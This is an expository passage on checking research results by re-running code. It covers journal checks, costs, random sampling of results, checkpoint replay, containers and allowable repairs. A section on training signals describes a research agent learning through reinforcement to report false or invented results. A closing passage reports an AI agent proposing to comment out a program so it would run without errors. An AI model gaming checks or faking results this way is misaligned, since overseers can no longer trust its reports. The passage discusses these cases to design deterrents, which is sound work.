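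All of the first 25 checks succeeded, and Eglen said in 2026 that no reproduction had failed yet. These results don't show how often ordinary papers would pass, because the checkers chose many of the papers themselves and authors could repair their code during the checks. Nüst and Eglen recommend telling only the author when a check fails, since public failures might discourage people from sharing code. Readers therefore can't conclude anything from a missing certificate.

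### What the checks find

The most recent evidence that journal rules improve reproducibility comes from political science. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI-assisted workflow to re-run the computations in 384 papers published in three leading journals from 2010 to 2025. Of the papers published before the journals adopted DA-RT, a set of commitments on data access and research transparency, 29.6% reproduced in full, compared with 79.8% of those published afterwards. Xu and Yang attribute the increase to verification requirements combined with rules on archiving data.

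A comparison over time cannot separate those two causes, and other research habits changed in the same years. Missing files seem to have been the main problem. Of the 251 papers with an accessible package, 237 (94.4%) reproduced in full, so most of the failures were papers with nothing to run. The workflow rebuilt each paper's software environment, so the rate might have been lower for someone who only followed the instructions.

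Journals' records show how much repair happens before publication. By the AEA data editor's count, the lab had received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript, and most papers needed no more than two rounds. The average includes conference papers, which are checked only lightly, so it probably understates the work a full article needs. The count doesn't include the share of packages that ran on the first attempt.

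*Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?*, a 2017 Inside Higher Ed article by AJPS editor William Jacoby and two data specialists, gives more detail on the journal's checks. By May of that year, 95 manuscripts had passed, after an average of 1.7 resubmissions. The "vast majority" of authors had to correct and resubmit their files at least once, mostly because of missing materials, codebooks with too little detail, or small differences between the output and the article. Authors could almost always fix the problems without major changes to the paper, and the checks had uncovered few serious research flaws. Jacoby's team was describing its own scheme, but the account is plausible. It gives a good reason to run the code, because most of the problems would have stayed hidden if staff had only checked that the files were there.

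Eglen and Nüst list similar faults from their own checks. Scripts contain file paths that exist only on the author's computer, or assume a particular operating system, such as Windows or Linux. Some can't run without manual steps, and others need software libraries that the author never mentioned. Many packages have no README.

### Journals that require sharing but run nothing

The *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* required authors to share data and code from its first issue in 2009, a decade before the AEA's data editor began checking packages. *Post-publication Replication*, by the Labor Dynamics Institute (the Cornell group behind Vilhuber's lab), describes an assessment of 274 of the journal's articles. All 274 came with some materials, but 122 relied on data that were confidential or proprietary or that the team would have had to obtain itself. The team tried to reproduce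 the other 152 and succeeded fully with 68 (44.7%) and partly with 66 (43.4%). Using the published files, the team could therefore fully confirm only a quarter of the articles assessed.

A newer study, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, found a much higher rate. It covers 110 articles from leading journals with mandatory sharing, and more than 85% of the published claims were reproducible. The two results are hard to compare because one counts claims and the other counts whole articles. The newer sample probably also includes journals that re-run code as well as collecting it, so it can't show what sharing achieves alone. Reproducible results also don't guarantee correct code. An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reported coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

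Outside the social sciences, the *Science* family journals require a data availability statement. Every paper in a recent analysis had one, but only 69% shared data online or in the supplement, according to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*. Many authors also left out code that readers would need.

### Withholding publication and awarding badges

Results from the AEA and AJPS checks are easier to interpret than conference badges because the checks are compulsory. EuroSys authors can skip the evaluation, but AJPS requires verification of every paper with a data analysis unless it has an exemption, which the article must disclose. Jacoby's team acknowledged that some selection remains because researchers who dislike the policy can submit elsewhere.

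Editors rarely withdraw an acceptance because a paper fails verification. In 2017 AJPS knew of one case in which this might happen, and that check was still in progress. The power to withhold publication mostly gives authors time to fix problems. Verification added a median of 53 days at AJPS, more than twice as long as recent EuroSys committees had for a whole evaluation. The first report took a median of 20 days.

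Some conferences also withhold publication. USENIX Security does so if the artifact is not available, and STAI-X 2026 excluded accepted papers from its proceedings until their authors had resolved every reproducibility issue. Dong and colleagues, who ran the STAI-X checks with an AI agent and human reviewers, raised 20 issues in ten of the 36 papers. The authors resolved all of them through replies and repairs, though for some papers nobody confirmed a full reproduction.

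Journals can also reward authors whose results pass a check. One journal of the American Society of Civil Engineers offers free open access publication to papers whose results its reproducibility editors have verified, according to SPARC (2021). This may attract authors who have already documented their code, but others can skip the check, which they could not do if it were a condition of publication.

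## What re-running costs and how to choose what to re-run

The AEA's lab can check every article because it has students to do the work. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022) report in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* that the lab has about 50 students over a year, with 15 to 20 checking papers in any given week. Most checkers have far less help. A reader with a few days and a few hundred dollars to check a research agent's report of 20 results must decide which results to re-run and how thoroughly. That decision depends on how much time and money each re-run takes.

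### What re-running has cost so far

Re-running an experiment takes working hours, GPU time, and sometimes software licences or fees for a commercial model. When an AI agent does the checking, running its language model also costs money. An experiment can need little of one resource and a lot of another. A statistical analysis that finishes in a minute may take days to get running if it came without instructions, while a well-packaged training script may need five minutes of attention and a week of GPU time.

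Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) report in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* that they spent about 650 person-hours, or 6.5 per package, on 100 packages of code and data from papers at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. One of them spent 500 hours trying to run all 100. A second person spent another 150 on the packages the first had failed to get working, and of the 37 that had not run at all, got one to run in part. That so much extra work achieved so little is a good reason to set a time limit before starting. The team allowed itself two hours to work out how to run a package that came without documentation.

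Journals report similar figures. In 2017 the checks at the *American Journal of Political Science* took an average of eight person-hours per manuscript, including preparing the files for public release, according to Inside Higher Ed. The AEA's student checkers earned $13.45 an hour at the end of 2021. At that wage, the 6.5 hours for an ICSE package would cost $87, but the two people who did it each had more than 12 years of software development experience and would normally cost several times as much.

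AI agents are much cheaper on papers that are easy to run. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, built Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's code and data. With the best of the three models they tried, Artisan cost an average of $0.45 in model usage and took an average of 48 minutes per table. The medians were lower, at $0.39 and 28 minutes, because a few tables took hours. The median cost was $0.32 for a full reproduction and $0.67 when the numbers did not match. The selection of papers was favorable. Baek and Pradel started with 114 papers whose artifacts had earned badges and kept 23, after removing those that did not use containers, needed GPUs or private online services, or had no table that a person could reproduce within eight hours.

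At the STAI-X conference, Dong and colleagues had agents read the code behind every table and figure in a paper's main text and run what they could, with a limit of 30 minutes per table or figure. In 30 repeat audits, the agents took a median of 40 minutes per paper and used an average of 25 million tokens per audit. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which model providers charge. In the original audit of all 36 papers, the agents' commands ran for 6.34 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per paper, so they can't have included many long experiments.

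Testing how far a result depends on the analysts' choices costs more than re-running it. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents ran this test on the main estimates of ten management papers that had already passed a reproduction check. The median was $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper.

In machine learning, most of the money goes to GPUs. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. They budgeted at most 96 hours per paper on an H100, a data-center GPU made by Nvidia, and priced an hour at $2, so no attempt could use more than $192 of GPU time. The average attempt cost $12.21, of which 78% was GPU time. That average understates the price of a complete re-run, because the agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 available hours and often stopped without a result. The total cost of all attempts was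 $66 per successful attempt.

The person re-running an experiment often doesn't have to pay for the computing. The AEA funds its student checkers, but Cornell contributes the computer time for hundreds of re-runs, according to the AEA Data Editor. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) announced a public challenge to reproduce papers from a large machine learning conference and offered the first 750 participants $20 each in GPU credit, enough for ten hours on an H100 at $2 an hour.

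None of these figures include paid access to commercial models. Baek and Pradel dropped nine papers that depended on private online services, and Salunkhe and colleagues excluded 15 of the 200 they considered because the experiments needed a paid or closed model service. They wanted to keep costs predictable, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means nobody has measured the cost of re-running a common kind of AI experiment. If the test script in the fine-tuning example sent every answer to a commercial model for grading, a checker would have to pay for all the grading again. Licences can be an obstacle in older fields too, because most of the software economists use, such as Stata and Matlab, is proprietary.

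| Source | What was checked | People's time | Agent's model use and time | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 ICSE packages | About 650 hours, 6.5 per package | None | Not reported |
| Inside Higher Ed | Manuscripts at a political science journal | 8 hours per manuscript | None | Not reported |
| Baek and Pradel | 60 tables | Not reported | $0.45 and 48 minutes per table | None |
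| Dong and colleagues | 30 repeat audits | Not reported | About 25 million tokens (mean) and 40 minutes (median) per paper | Not reported |
| *When AI Analysts Disagree* | Robustness of 10 papers | Not reported | $56 and 3.2 hours per paper (medians) | Not reported |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 396 attempts on 100 papers | Not reported | About $2.70 per attempt | About $9.50 per attempt, with a limit of 96 hours ($192) |

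The rows use different units, so the $0.45 for a table and the $56 for a paper can't be compared directly. The agent figures also leave out the time people spent building the system, choosing the papers and reading the output.

### The cost of a full re-run

The six training runs in the fine-tuning example take 24 GPU-hours, or $48 at the H100 price of $2 an hour, and testing adds a little more. At the students' wage, 6.5 hours of a person's time would cost $87, so labor would cost more than computing. Computing would cost more than labor above about 44 GPU-hours.

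A full re-run takes about as much computing as the runs that produced the reported numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which is about checking whether developers of large models follow rules on training, rejects full re-runs for such models because they take too much computing. A re-run still takes less computing than the whole project, because it skips the search for settings. Before its final runs, the research agent might have tried 12 combinations of settings for the new method, at 4 GPU-hours each. The project would then have used 72 GPU-hours, 48 for the search and 24 for the final runs, and the re-run would need only 24. Because it skips the search, a re-run can't check whether the search was fair. If the agent tried 12 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, the re-run will still reproduce the reported 81.4% and 80.2%.

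The checker often has to estimate how much computing a re-run will need. Salunkhe and colleagues found the computing requirement in the paper in only 20 of their 100 cases and had to work out the rest from the reported settings. Timing a few training steps and multiplying the time per step by the total number of steps gives a reasonable estimate. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated segments of a fine-tuning run on a seven-billion-parameter model, and the time grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, at about 3.6 seconds per step.

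### Cheaper checks and what they give up

Re-running only the smallest experiment that still supports the claim saves money. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest reported configuration that still established the main claim. For a paper on adapting image-and-text models, they chose to check the accuracy of one small model on one set of satellite images, 79.42%. The configuration must come from the paper so that the checker has a reported number to compare with. If the report in the fine-tuning example also gave scores for a smaller model that trains in half an hour, re-running those six runs would take 3 GPU-hours and cost $6. A match would support the claim that the method works, but it would leave the 81.4% unchecked, and the advantage might not hold for the larger model.

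A checker can also re-run fewer seeds. One run per method takes 8 GPU-hours, or $16. The logs should record a score for each seed, so the checker can compare the new score with the logged score for that seed. The checker should choose the seed, because an author could pick a run that is known to work. One run per method cannot confirm an average over three seeds, or how much the scores vary between seeds.

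If the author released the trained weights, the checker can skip training and run only the test script. If scoring a model takes ten minutes, all six take one GPU-hour, or $2. Running the script catches a score that the author invented, miscopied or took from another model. But the weights could still come from a different method or from training on the test examples, as with the large models that conference reviewers cannot retrain.

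Starting from the saved outputs takes even less compute. Baek and Pradel sort reproduction scripts into three types by depth. A full reproduction goes as far back as possible and generates the raw data again. A last-mile reproduction skips slow steps and recomputes the table from saved data. A copied result comes from a file that already contains the reported number. In the fine-tuning example, a last-mile script could read the six models' answers on the test set, count the correct ones and average over the seeds. A script that copies the result would open a results file and print 81.4%.

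Last-mile checks are worth doing because they take seconds and find wrong averages, mislabeled columns and numbers from the wrong run, which are common faults in agents' reports. Baek and Pradel accept them as valid because some full reproductions would take hundreds of hours, and half of the 60 reference scripts they wrote go no deeper. But a last-mile check assumes the saved answers are correct. Copying a result confirms nothing, so Artisan uses a second language model to reject scripts that do this. All three kinds of script can print the same table, so the checker has to read the script to know the depth. The checker should report the depth with the verdict, because a match at last-mile depth is much weaker evidence than a match after retraining.

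### Replaying parts of a training run

When training takes days, a checker can repeat a few randomly chosen parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced and named this method. During training, the author saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which training examples were used between them. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy. If the two agree within a tolerance, that part of the training probably took place as recorded.

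Restarting training from a checkpoint requires more than the model's weights. Xia and colleagues list what else the checkpoint must contain, including the training algorithm's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Without these, the repeated steps can diverge from the original ones even when both parties are honest.

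A checker can calculate how many stretches to replay. If a share s of the stretches never took place as recorded and the checker replays k of them, chosen at random, each draw lands on a genuine stretch with probability at most 1 − s, so the run passes with probability at most (1 − s)^k. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on small networks with up to 500,000 parameters, replaying ten stretches of 50 steps. By the formula, at most 35% of runs should pass when a tenth of the training is fabricated, 3% when three-tenths are, and 0.1% when half is. They measured 31–49%, 2–4% and 0%. Most of the excess in the runs with a tenth fabricated was due to chance in the draws, though one run passed because a stretch was only partly fabricated and the tolerance was loose. Catching 95% of runs with a tenth fabricated would take 29 stretches.

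The replay took at most 1.4 seconds for these small models, but Nguyen and colleagues' whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because the checker also trained a reference model. Replay saves computation only if the checker does without the reference model or uses it for many submissions.

Replaying a tenth of the steps can also take much more than a tenth of the training time. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three faults. They then chose ten steps at random to check. To reach a chosen step, the checking program had to start from an earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps in between. It found a fault at the eighth step it examined, after replaying 34 steps. The check took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

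Making a result checkable also requires extra storage and computing time from the author. *Verde* (2025) describes a method for settling disputes between two parties who trained the same model and got different results. The parties compare checkpoints, find the first interval where they diverge, train through that interval again with finer checkpoints, and repeat until a single step remains. With N checkpoints at each level, they repeat a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on of the training. For N = 100 this is under 1.1%, but storing the checkpoints takes a few terabytes. Settings that make a GPU repeat its arithmetic exactly let the checker require a bitwise match, but they slow down the original run. Together with record keeping, they added 13% to 50% to the training time of Xia and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models, depending on the length of the texts.

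Replay needs checkpoints that most authors don't save, and it can easily miss a single altered step. It also checks only the training, so the checker still has to run the test script on the final model. Later research showed that a forger can create training records that pass this kind of check using less computing than honest training. Replay is therefore better at catching mistakes and careless fabrication than determined cheating.

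For the fine-tuning example, the options compare as follows, given the running times assumed above.

| Check | GPU-hours | Cost | What it leaves unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test all six models | 24 | $48 | How the agent found the settings |
| Train and test one model per method | 8 | $16 | The averages over three seeds |
| Repeat all six runs with a smaller model | 3 | $6 | The scores of 81.4% and 80.2% |
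| Replay a tenth of each training run | 2.4 or more | $4.80 or more | The rest of the training, and the test scores |
| Test the six saved models | 1 | $2 | Whether the described training produced them |
| Recount the saved answers | 0 | $0 | Whether the models gave those answers |

### Choosing by importance and by chance

According to the think tank IFP, four factors determine whether a replication is worth funding: the probability that it would overturn the finding, the attention the study would otherwise receive, the share of that attention that a failed replication would prevent, and the cost relative to a new study. The same factors work for re-runs. In the fine-tuning report, the comparison between 81.4% and 80.2% comes first because readers will use it to decide whether to adopt the method. A table of memory use in the appendix can wait, unless someone plans to buy hardware based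 on it.

The probability of an error is the hardest of the four to judge. A missing log or an implausibly smooth series of scores is a reason to look closer, but checking only what looks suspicious can miss errors. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes were. They spent about 80% of their checks on the most unusual 15% of steps and drew the rest at random from the remaining steps. In test runs where some steps used four times the agreed learning rate, this guided selection needed fewer checks than random selection to have a 90% chance of hitting one of those steps. It cut the median checking time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the fault was a skipped weight update, none of the altered steps ranked among the most unusual, and the guided checks took 38% longer than random ones. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks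 using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real checker would not have.

The same probably applies to whole results. A false result that looks ordinary will never reach the top of a list of suspicious ones. A checker should therefore always re-run the most important result and a random sample of the others.

### Drawing the sample after the report is final

The checker has to draw the results to re-run after the author has finished the report. An author, human or AI, who knows in advance which five results the checker will re-run has little reason to take care over the rest. Conference authors who choose which claims reviewers check are in a similar position. The author should first hand over the report with its code, logs and saved outputs, or publish a fingerprint of all these files so that any later change is detectable. The checker then numbers the results and draws from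 the list.

The author must not be able to predict or influence the draw. Xia and colleagues propose using a public service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, and taking the first numbers published after the author hands in the records. Anyone can then repeat the draw and confirm that the checker did not choose the results by hand. The method fails if the author can submit several versions and keep the one with the most convenient draw. Nguyen and colleagues' design prevents this by keeping a permanent record of every submission, including rejected ones. They also warn against revealing the draw in stages while the work is still going on, because after the last check the author knows that nobody will check the remaining work.

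Results that are expensive to re-run should stay on the list the checker draws from. If the checker draws one they can't afford to re-run, they can use a cheaper check and say so, or record the result as blocked. If they quietly drew again instead, authors would learn that nobody checks their most expensive experiments.

Suppose that a report contains N results, of which F are false, and the checker re-runs n of them. If a re-run always exposes a false result, the probability of finding at least one is

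P = 1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that all n choices fall on true results. With 20 results of which 2 are false, re-running 5 finds at least one with probability 45%, and re-running 10 with probability 76%. A 90% chance takes 14. With only one false result, the probability is simply the share re-run, so 5 re-runs find it a quarter of the time.

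False results can remain even when every re-run in a sample matches. If all 5 re-runs match, up to 8 of the 20 results could still be false at the usual 95% confidence level, because a sample of 5 would miss all 8 slightly more than 5% of the time. If all 10 match, up to 3 could still be false. A re-run may also fail to expose a false result. If re-running a false result exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 2 false results with 5 re-runs falls from 45% to 24%. But false results often share a cause, such as a faulty script, so finding one can lead the checker to the others.

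If each of the 20 results cost as much as the fine-tuning comparison, re-running all of them would cost $960 in GPU time. With $300, a checker could recount the saved answers behind every result, and re-run the main comparison in full for $48 and five of the other 19 results, chosen at random, for $240. If 2 of those 19 were false, there would be a 47% chance that the five included at least one.

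### Re-running as a training signal

Occasional re-runs can also influence reports that nobody checks. The developers of a research agent may train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high reward. If the reward depends only on how impressive a report looks, training can encourage the agent to report false results. Developers can counter this by re-running the experiments behind a share of the reports and penalizing those that fail.

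The size of the penalty follows from four quantities. Let p be the share of reports that someone re-runs, d the probability that a re-run exposes a false report, g the gain from an undetected false result compared with an honest report, and L the penalty for a detected one. A false report is caught with probability pd. On average it earns (1 − pd)g and loses pdL, so false reporting does not pay when

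pdL ≥ (1 − pd)g.

If a developer re-runs a tenth of the reports (p = 0.1) and each re-run of a false report exposes it (d = 1), the developer catches one false report in ten, and the penalty must be at least nine times the reward for success (9g). If a re-run exposes a false report only half the time (d = 0.5), the developer catches one in twenty, and the penalty must be at least 19g.

Xia and colleagues derive the same condition for a company that trains models for a client. If someone checks 10 of 200 training steps, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain when one step is false, but only 1.45 times when ten are. Similarly, if a checker re-runs 5 of the 20 results in a report, the penalty must exceed 3 times the gain when one result is false, but only about 1.2 times when two are. A single false number in a long report is therefore the hardest to deter.

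The calculation assumes that the agent or author cares only about the average outcome. This fits reinforcement learning fairly well, but a person may give extra weight to the risk of a ruined career. The calculation also assumes that a caught report brings no gain, that someone enforces the penalty, that the author cannot tell which reports will be re-run, and that each report is a separate decision. It covers only dishonesty that a penalty can discourage, not honest mistakes, which bring no intended gain, although the prospect of a re-run may lead an author to check the work more carefully.

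The calculation also assumes that honest reports never fail a re-run, which is unrealistic when GPUs give slightly different results each time. If a re-run wrongly flags an honest report with probability e, the penalty has to be at least (1 − pd)g / (p(d − e)). With p = 0.1, d = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the minimum penalty rises from 19g to about 21g, and the expected penalty for an honest report is about 0.1g. If that expected penalty grows too large, an agent may learn to avoid reporting anything ambitious.

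Checks that take little compute help because a developer can apply them to every report. Recounting the saved answers takes almost no compute, so p can be 1. If this exposes 30% of false reports, the penalty need only be about 2.3g, a quarter of what is necessary when the developer fully re-runs a tenth of reports. But the 30% is an average over different kinds of false report, and d is zero for an invented set of saved answers that adds up correctly. An agent that faced only this check could therefore learn to invent answers. Fully re-running a random tenth of reports as well would fix most of this problem. Neither check would catch a faulty test script, and a penalty cannot deter a false result that no re-run exposes.

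## Rebuilding the experiment in a clean environment

After choosing which results to re-run, the checker has to get the author's code working on a machine the author has never used. A careless setup can waste days or produce a match that doesn't confirm the reported result.

### From the author's files to a finished run

The checker first records exactly which version of the code and data to use. If the code is in Git, the usual version-tracking system, the checker notes the commit identifier, which specifies an exact state of all the files. For the data, the checker computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. Otherwise the author could update the files during the check, and two checkers might run different programs. The latest version may also be the wrong one. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to repair and repackage the code of 36 machine learning papers.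 In one case, the released code lacked the model architecture described in the paper, and the agent had to find another revision in the repository that had it.

Next, the checker moves saved outputs and caches out of the folder to a place the code can't read, keeping the old outputs for comparison. In the fine-tuning example, the folder may still hold the trained weights, the models' answers and a results file with 81.4% in it. Many training scripts look for a checkpoint first and stop without training if they find a finished one. A test script may also find the old answers and score those. In both cases, the checker sees 81.4% within seconds and may take it for a successful re-run. Caches outside the folder, such as preprocessed data in the user's home directory, cause the same problem, so a new machine or container is safer than a tidied old one.

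Missing inputs can be as misleading as leftover outputs. One of the 36 papers came with a data loader that skipped any file it failed to read. On a machine with a renamed software package, it read no files, yet the program finished without an error and wrote a plausible table. The repaired version stops unless it finds at least 1,000 recorded episodes. Counting the inputs takes a minute and catches such failures.

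The checker then installs pinned software, which means an exact version of every component. Without pinned versions, the installer fetches the newest ones, which may crash or may use a different default setting and give a different score. If the author named no versions, the checker has to guess. Muttakin and colleagues used the versions that were current two years before publication, to allow for the delay between running an experiment and publishing it. Before the full run, the checker tests the installation on a few examples.

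Once the software is in place, the checker cuts off the network. A script with internet access can download a newer dataset, a model file that has changed since the original run, or the author's finished results. If the experiment needs a remote model, the checker can allow that one address and save every request and response.

The checker then runs the author's declared command with the author's settings. A command pieced together from the scripts may run a different experiment, because default settings often differ from the ones in the paper. Declared commands can also be wrong. In one ICSE package, the declared command for starting the container lacked the option that gives it GPU access. The program reported a "division by zero", and finding the cause took five hours.

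The checker saves every command and its output, including the failures, along with the installed versions and the hardware. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a mismatch came from the author's code or from the checker's setup. Muttakin and colleagues kept such a record for each package they tried. Four outside evaluators used the records to repeat 20 of the attempts and agreed with the original classification in 19. The one disagreement arose because an evaluator's computer already had build tools that the clean container lacked. Omissions like this go unnoticed on a computer in daily use because the missing software is often already installed.

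### What a container fixes and what it leaves open

Most checkers build the environment in a container, usually with a program called Docker. A text file called a Dockerfile specifies a starting point and lists the commands that install everything else. Docker runs the commands and saves the resulting file system as an image. A container is a running copy of that image, isolated from the other programs on the machine.

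Sharing a Docker image preserves an environment more reliably than sharing the Dockerfile used to build it. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed 56 publications and found that some promised an identical environment from either one, while others warned that a rebuilt image would probably differ from the original. The warning is right for most Dockerfiles. A typical Dockerfile starts from an image with a label such as "python:3.13-slim" and installs packages from a list. The maintainers can move the label to a new image at any time, and a package listed without a version number will be a newer version next year. The build may therefore succeed but produce a different environment.

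Two kinds of pinning keep the environment from changing between rebuilds. An image digest is a hash of the image's contents, so a recipe that names the digest instead of the label always starts from the same files. A lock file lists the exact version of every package the project uses, including the packages that other packages need, and often a hash of each download. It usually covers the packages of only one programming language, so the image digest is needed to fix the versions of the system libraries. Pinning also stops security updates, but this matters very little for a container that runs one experiment without a network connection.

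Pinning a file does not keep it available. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that software projects had uploaded in 2023 and could retrieve only 1,541 (43%). *Shipwright* (2021) found that more than 26% of a sample of public Dockerfiles no longer built, often because something outside the file had changed. It is therefore safest to deposit the image in an archive that issues DOIs and to include the recipe used to build it, so that readers can see what went into the image.

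Even a perfectly preserved image leaves several things open:

- A container uses the operating system kernel of the machine it runs on, and an image for one type of processor may not run on another.
- The GPU and its driver belong to the host machine. A version of the machine learning framework that doesn't suit the driver may install without complaint and fail at the first calculation. A different GPU model can also change the numbers slightly.
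- Data that the code downloads during the run are outside the image, and their owner can change or remove them.
- The image can't preserve a remote model. If a commercial model grades the answers, its provider can update or retire it, and no lock file will bring it back.

### Code Ocean capsules and old code

A capsule is a package for re-running a paper's code on Code Ocean. It contains the code, data, metadata and a complete computing environment, and a reader can run it in a web browser without installing anything (*Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration*, 2025). A published capsule has a DOI and a version number, and anyone can export it and run it elsewhere (Code Ocean, *Your published capsule*).

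Code Ocean staff check each capsule before publication. Authors must install all software when they build the environment, not during the run, and put the data in the capsule, because web addresses change. They must also delete leftover logs and caches. Staff confirm that pressing the "run" button gives results, and that these are identical or very close each time, but they do not check whether the results match the article. A capsule is good evidence that the code runs, but a checker still has to compare the numbers with those in the article.

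Journals have mainly used capsules to let peer reviewers try the code. Editors receive a private copy and pass it to the reviewers. Since September 2024, authors have been able to use Code Ocean when they submit to any Nature-branded journal (*Code Ocean and Springer Nature expand partnership across the Nature Portfolio*, 2024). *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, 2026), a presentation for the publisher, reports that between 25% and 41% of authors accepted the offer, based on submissions from November 2023 to March 2024. About 25% of reviewers reported checking the code, even though the journals gave them free computing time. Publication in a journal that offers capsules is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer ran the code. Code Ocean also warns that it may not suit code that needs specialized hardware.

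There is little evidence on how well old capsules still run. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench*, a test of whether AI agents can re-run published code, by narrowing 5,090 capsules to 90 that also reproduced their results on a local machine. But they filtered by field, programming language, size and running time too, so the share they kept doesn't show how many capsules still run.

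Notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output, need extra care because saved tables and charts stay in the file even if the code no longer works. The author may also have run the pieces of code out of order or deleted one that the others need. A checker should clear the outputs, restart the program and run everything from top to bottom.

Shared R scripts often lack the information needed to rebuild their environment. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, looked for 296 R projects on a free research repository and found 264 still there. Of these, 98.8% had no formal list of the software they needed. A script that runs without errors may still give different numbers from those reported. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) checked this for three datasets whose scripts ran without errors.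 In one, the results may have differed because a library was no longer available for the newer version of R.

### One hundred software engineering packages

Muttakin and colleagues measured how often these problems stop a re-run, using packages from papers at the ICSE conference. They collected all 1,372 research papers from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 1,085 linked to a package, 941 of the links still worked, and 796 packages contained something to run. The team drew a random sample of 100 from the 796, in proportion to the number from each year, so the sample excludes the 42% of papers that offered nothing to run. They tried each package in an isolated environment, using seven machines in total, and normally gave up on a problem after four hours if the package was poorly documented.

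Forty packages ran in full, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all. Of the 40, 13 (32.5%) needed no change, 6 needed repairs of less than an hour and 15 needed longer ones. (These counts leave six packages unaccounted for.)

Only 14 of the 40 reproduced the original results, while 12 gave different outputs and 2 gave no output. The team could not judge the other 12, mostly because the authors had not explained how to compare the output with the paper. Eight of the 100 packages ran without any change and matched the paper.

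The team most often repaired the software environment, in 57 packages, usually by installing missing software or resolving version conflicts. They also corrected the instructions in 31 packages, changed the source code in 22, rearranged folders in 16 and edited configuration files in 6.

Of the 60 packages that failed wholly or in part, 55 had problems with the environment and 42 had inadequate documentation. The most common omission was the operating system or hardware, followed by the list of required software and then the version numbers. Of the packages missing all three, 8% ran in full, compared with 78.8% of those missing none. Careful authors probably write both better instructions and better code, so the instructions can't account for the whole difference.

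A long list of versions can still be faulty. One package pinned more than 100 Python packages, some of them at locations on one author's computer. The list seemed to include everything that author had installed, rather than only what the project needed. The authors could have found the fault by testing the package on a clean machine before releasing it.

Packages with a container ran in full about 67% of the time, compared with 31% for packages with source code only. When a container failed, the team could not fix it in 57% of cases, often because they could not see or change what was inside. Newer packages were not clearly more likely to run in full, with 8 of 11 from 2021 doing so, compared with 7 of 22 from 2024.

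These figures depend on two experienced developers and the machines they had. Some packages needed more memory or larger GPUs, and someone else might have got a few more running. The 36 packages that didn't run should be recorded as "blocked", which is not evidence against the papers.

### Which repairs a checker may make

Because so few packages run unchanged, a checker who does not edit the code will rarely get a result. But any repair could change the experiment. A useful test is whether the checker would make the same repair without knowing the reported score.

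| Change in the fine-tuning example | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a path that exists only on the author's computer | Yes | The code reads the same data |
| Install a library the author forgot to list | Yes | The code can't run without it, but the version is a guess |
| Halve the batch size to fit a smaller GPU | Borderline | It can change how the model learns |
| Write a missing script that averages the scores | Borderline | The checker has to decide how to average |
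| Fix a bug in the test script | As a separate run | The reported score may depend on the bug |
| Raise the learning rate because the score came out too low | No | It tunes the experiment to the expected answer |

People re-running an experiment often have to decide whether to keep the original batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. Muttakin and colleagues changed it in some cases where they lacked the hardware for the original size. Matching results after such a change are still encouraging, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against the reported result, because the smaller batch may have caused it.

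Missing scripts are harder, because the checker has to fill the gap from the paper's description. Wang, Meng and colleagues describe a paper that did not explain how to combine four distances into one score. An agent added them up and reported 60, whereas the paper had reported their average, 15. A checker who has seen the target may be tempted to try different formulas until one gives 15. For the human re-runs that served as their reference, Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore required people to document such ambiguities instead of choosing the reading that came closest to the published score. The people doing the re-runs also had to settle unspecified choices, such as seeds, before looking at their results, and could not discard a valid run because its number disagreed with the published one.

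The released code for another of the 36 papers had a bug that gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. One agent that ran it as released got a loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 8.898. With the labels corrected, the loss was 2.288, close to the paper's 2.303. The original run presumably had the images arranged correctly. A fair verdict is that the released files do not reproduce the reported loss as they stand, but do after one specific fix.

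The paper and the code may also contradict each other. One paper gave a learning rate of 0.0001, while its code used 0.001. Wang, Meng and colleagues follow the paper in such cases and flag the conflict. This makes sense if the aim is to test the experiment described in the paper. But the reported number may have come from the released code, and a checker who corrects the code first won't discover that. If the budget allows two runs, it is better to run the released code first, then the corrected version, and report both results.

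Some repairs to code stop it from running the experiment. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent set up the code of security papers. During development, the agent once proposed commenting out an entire program, which would then have finished without errors because it did nothing.

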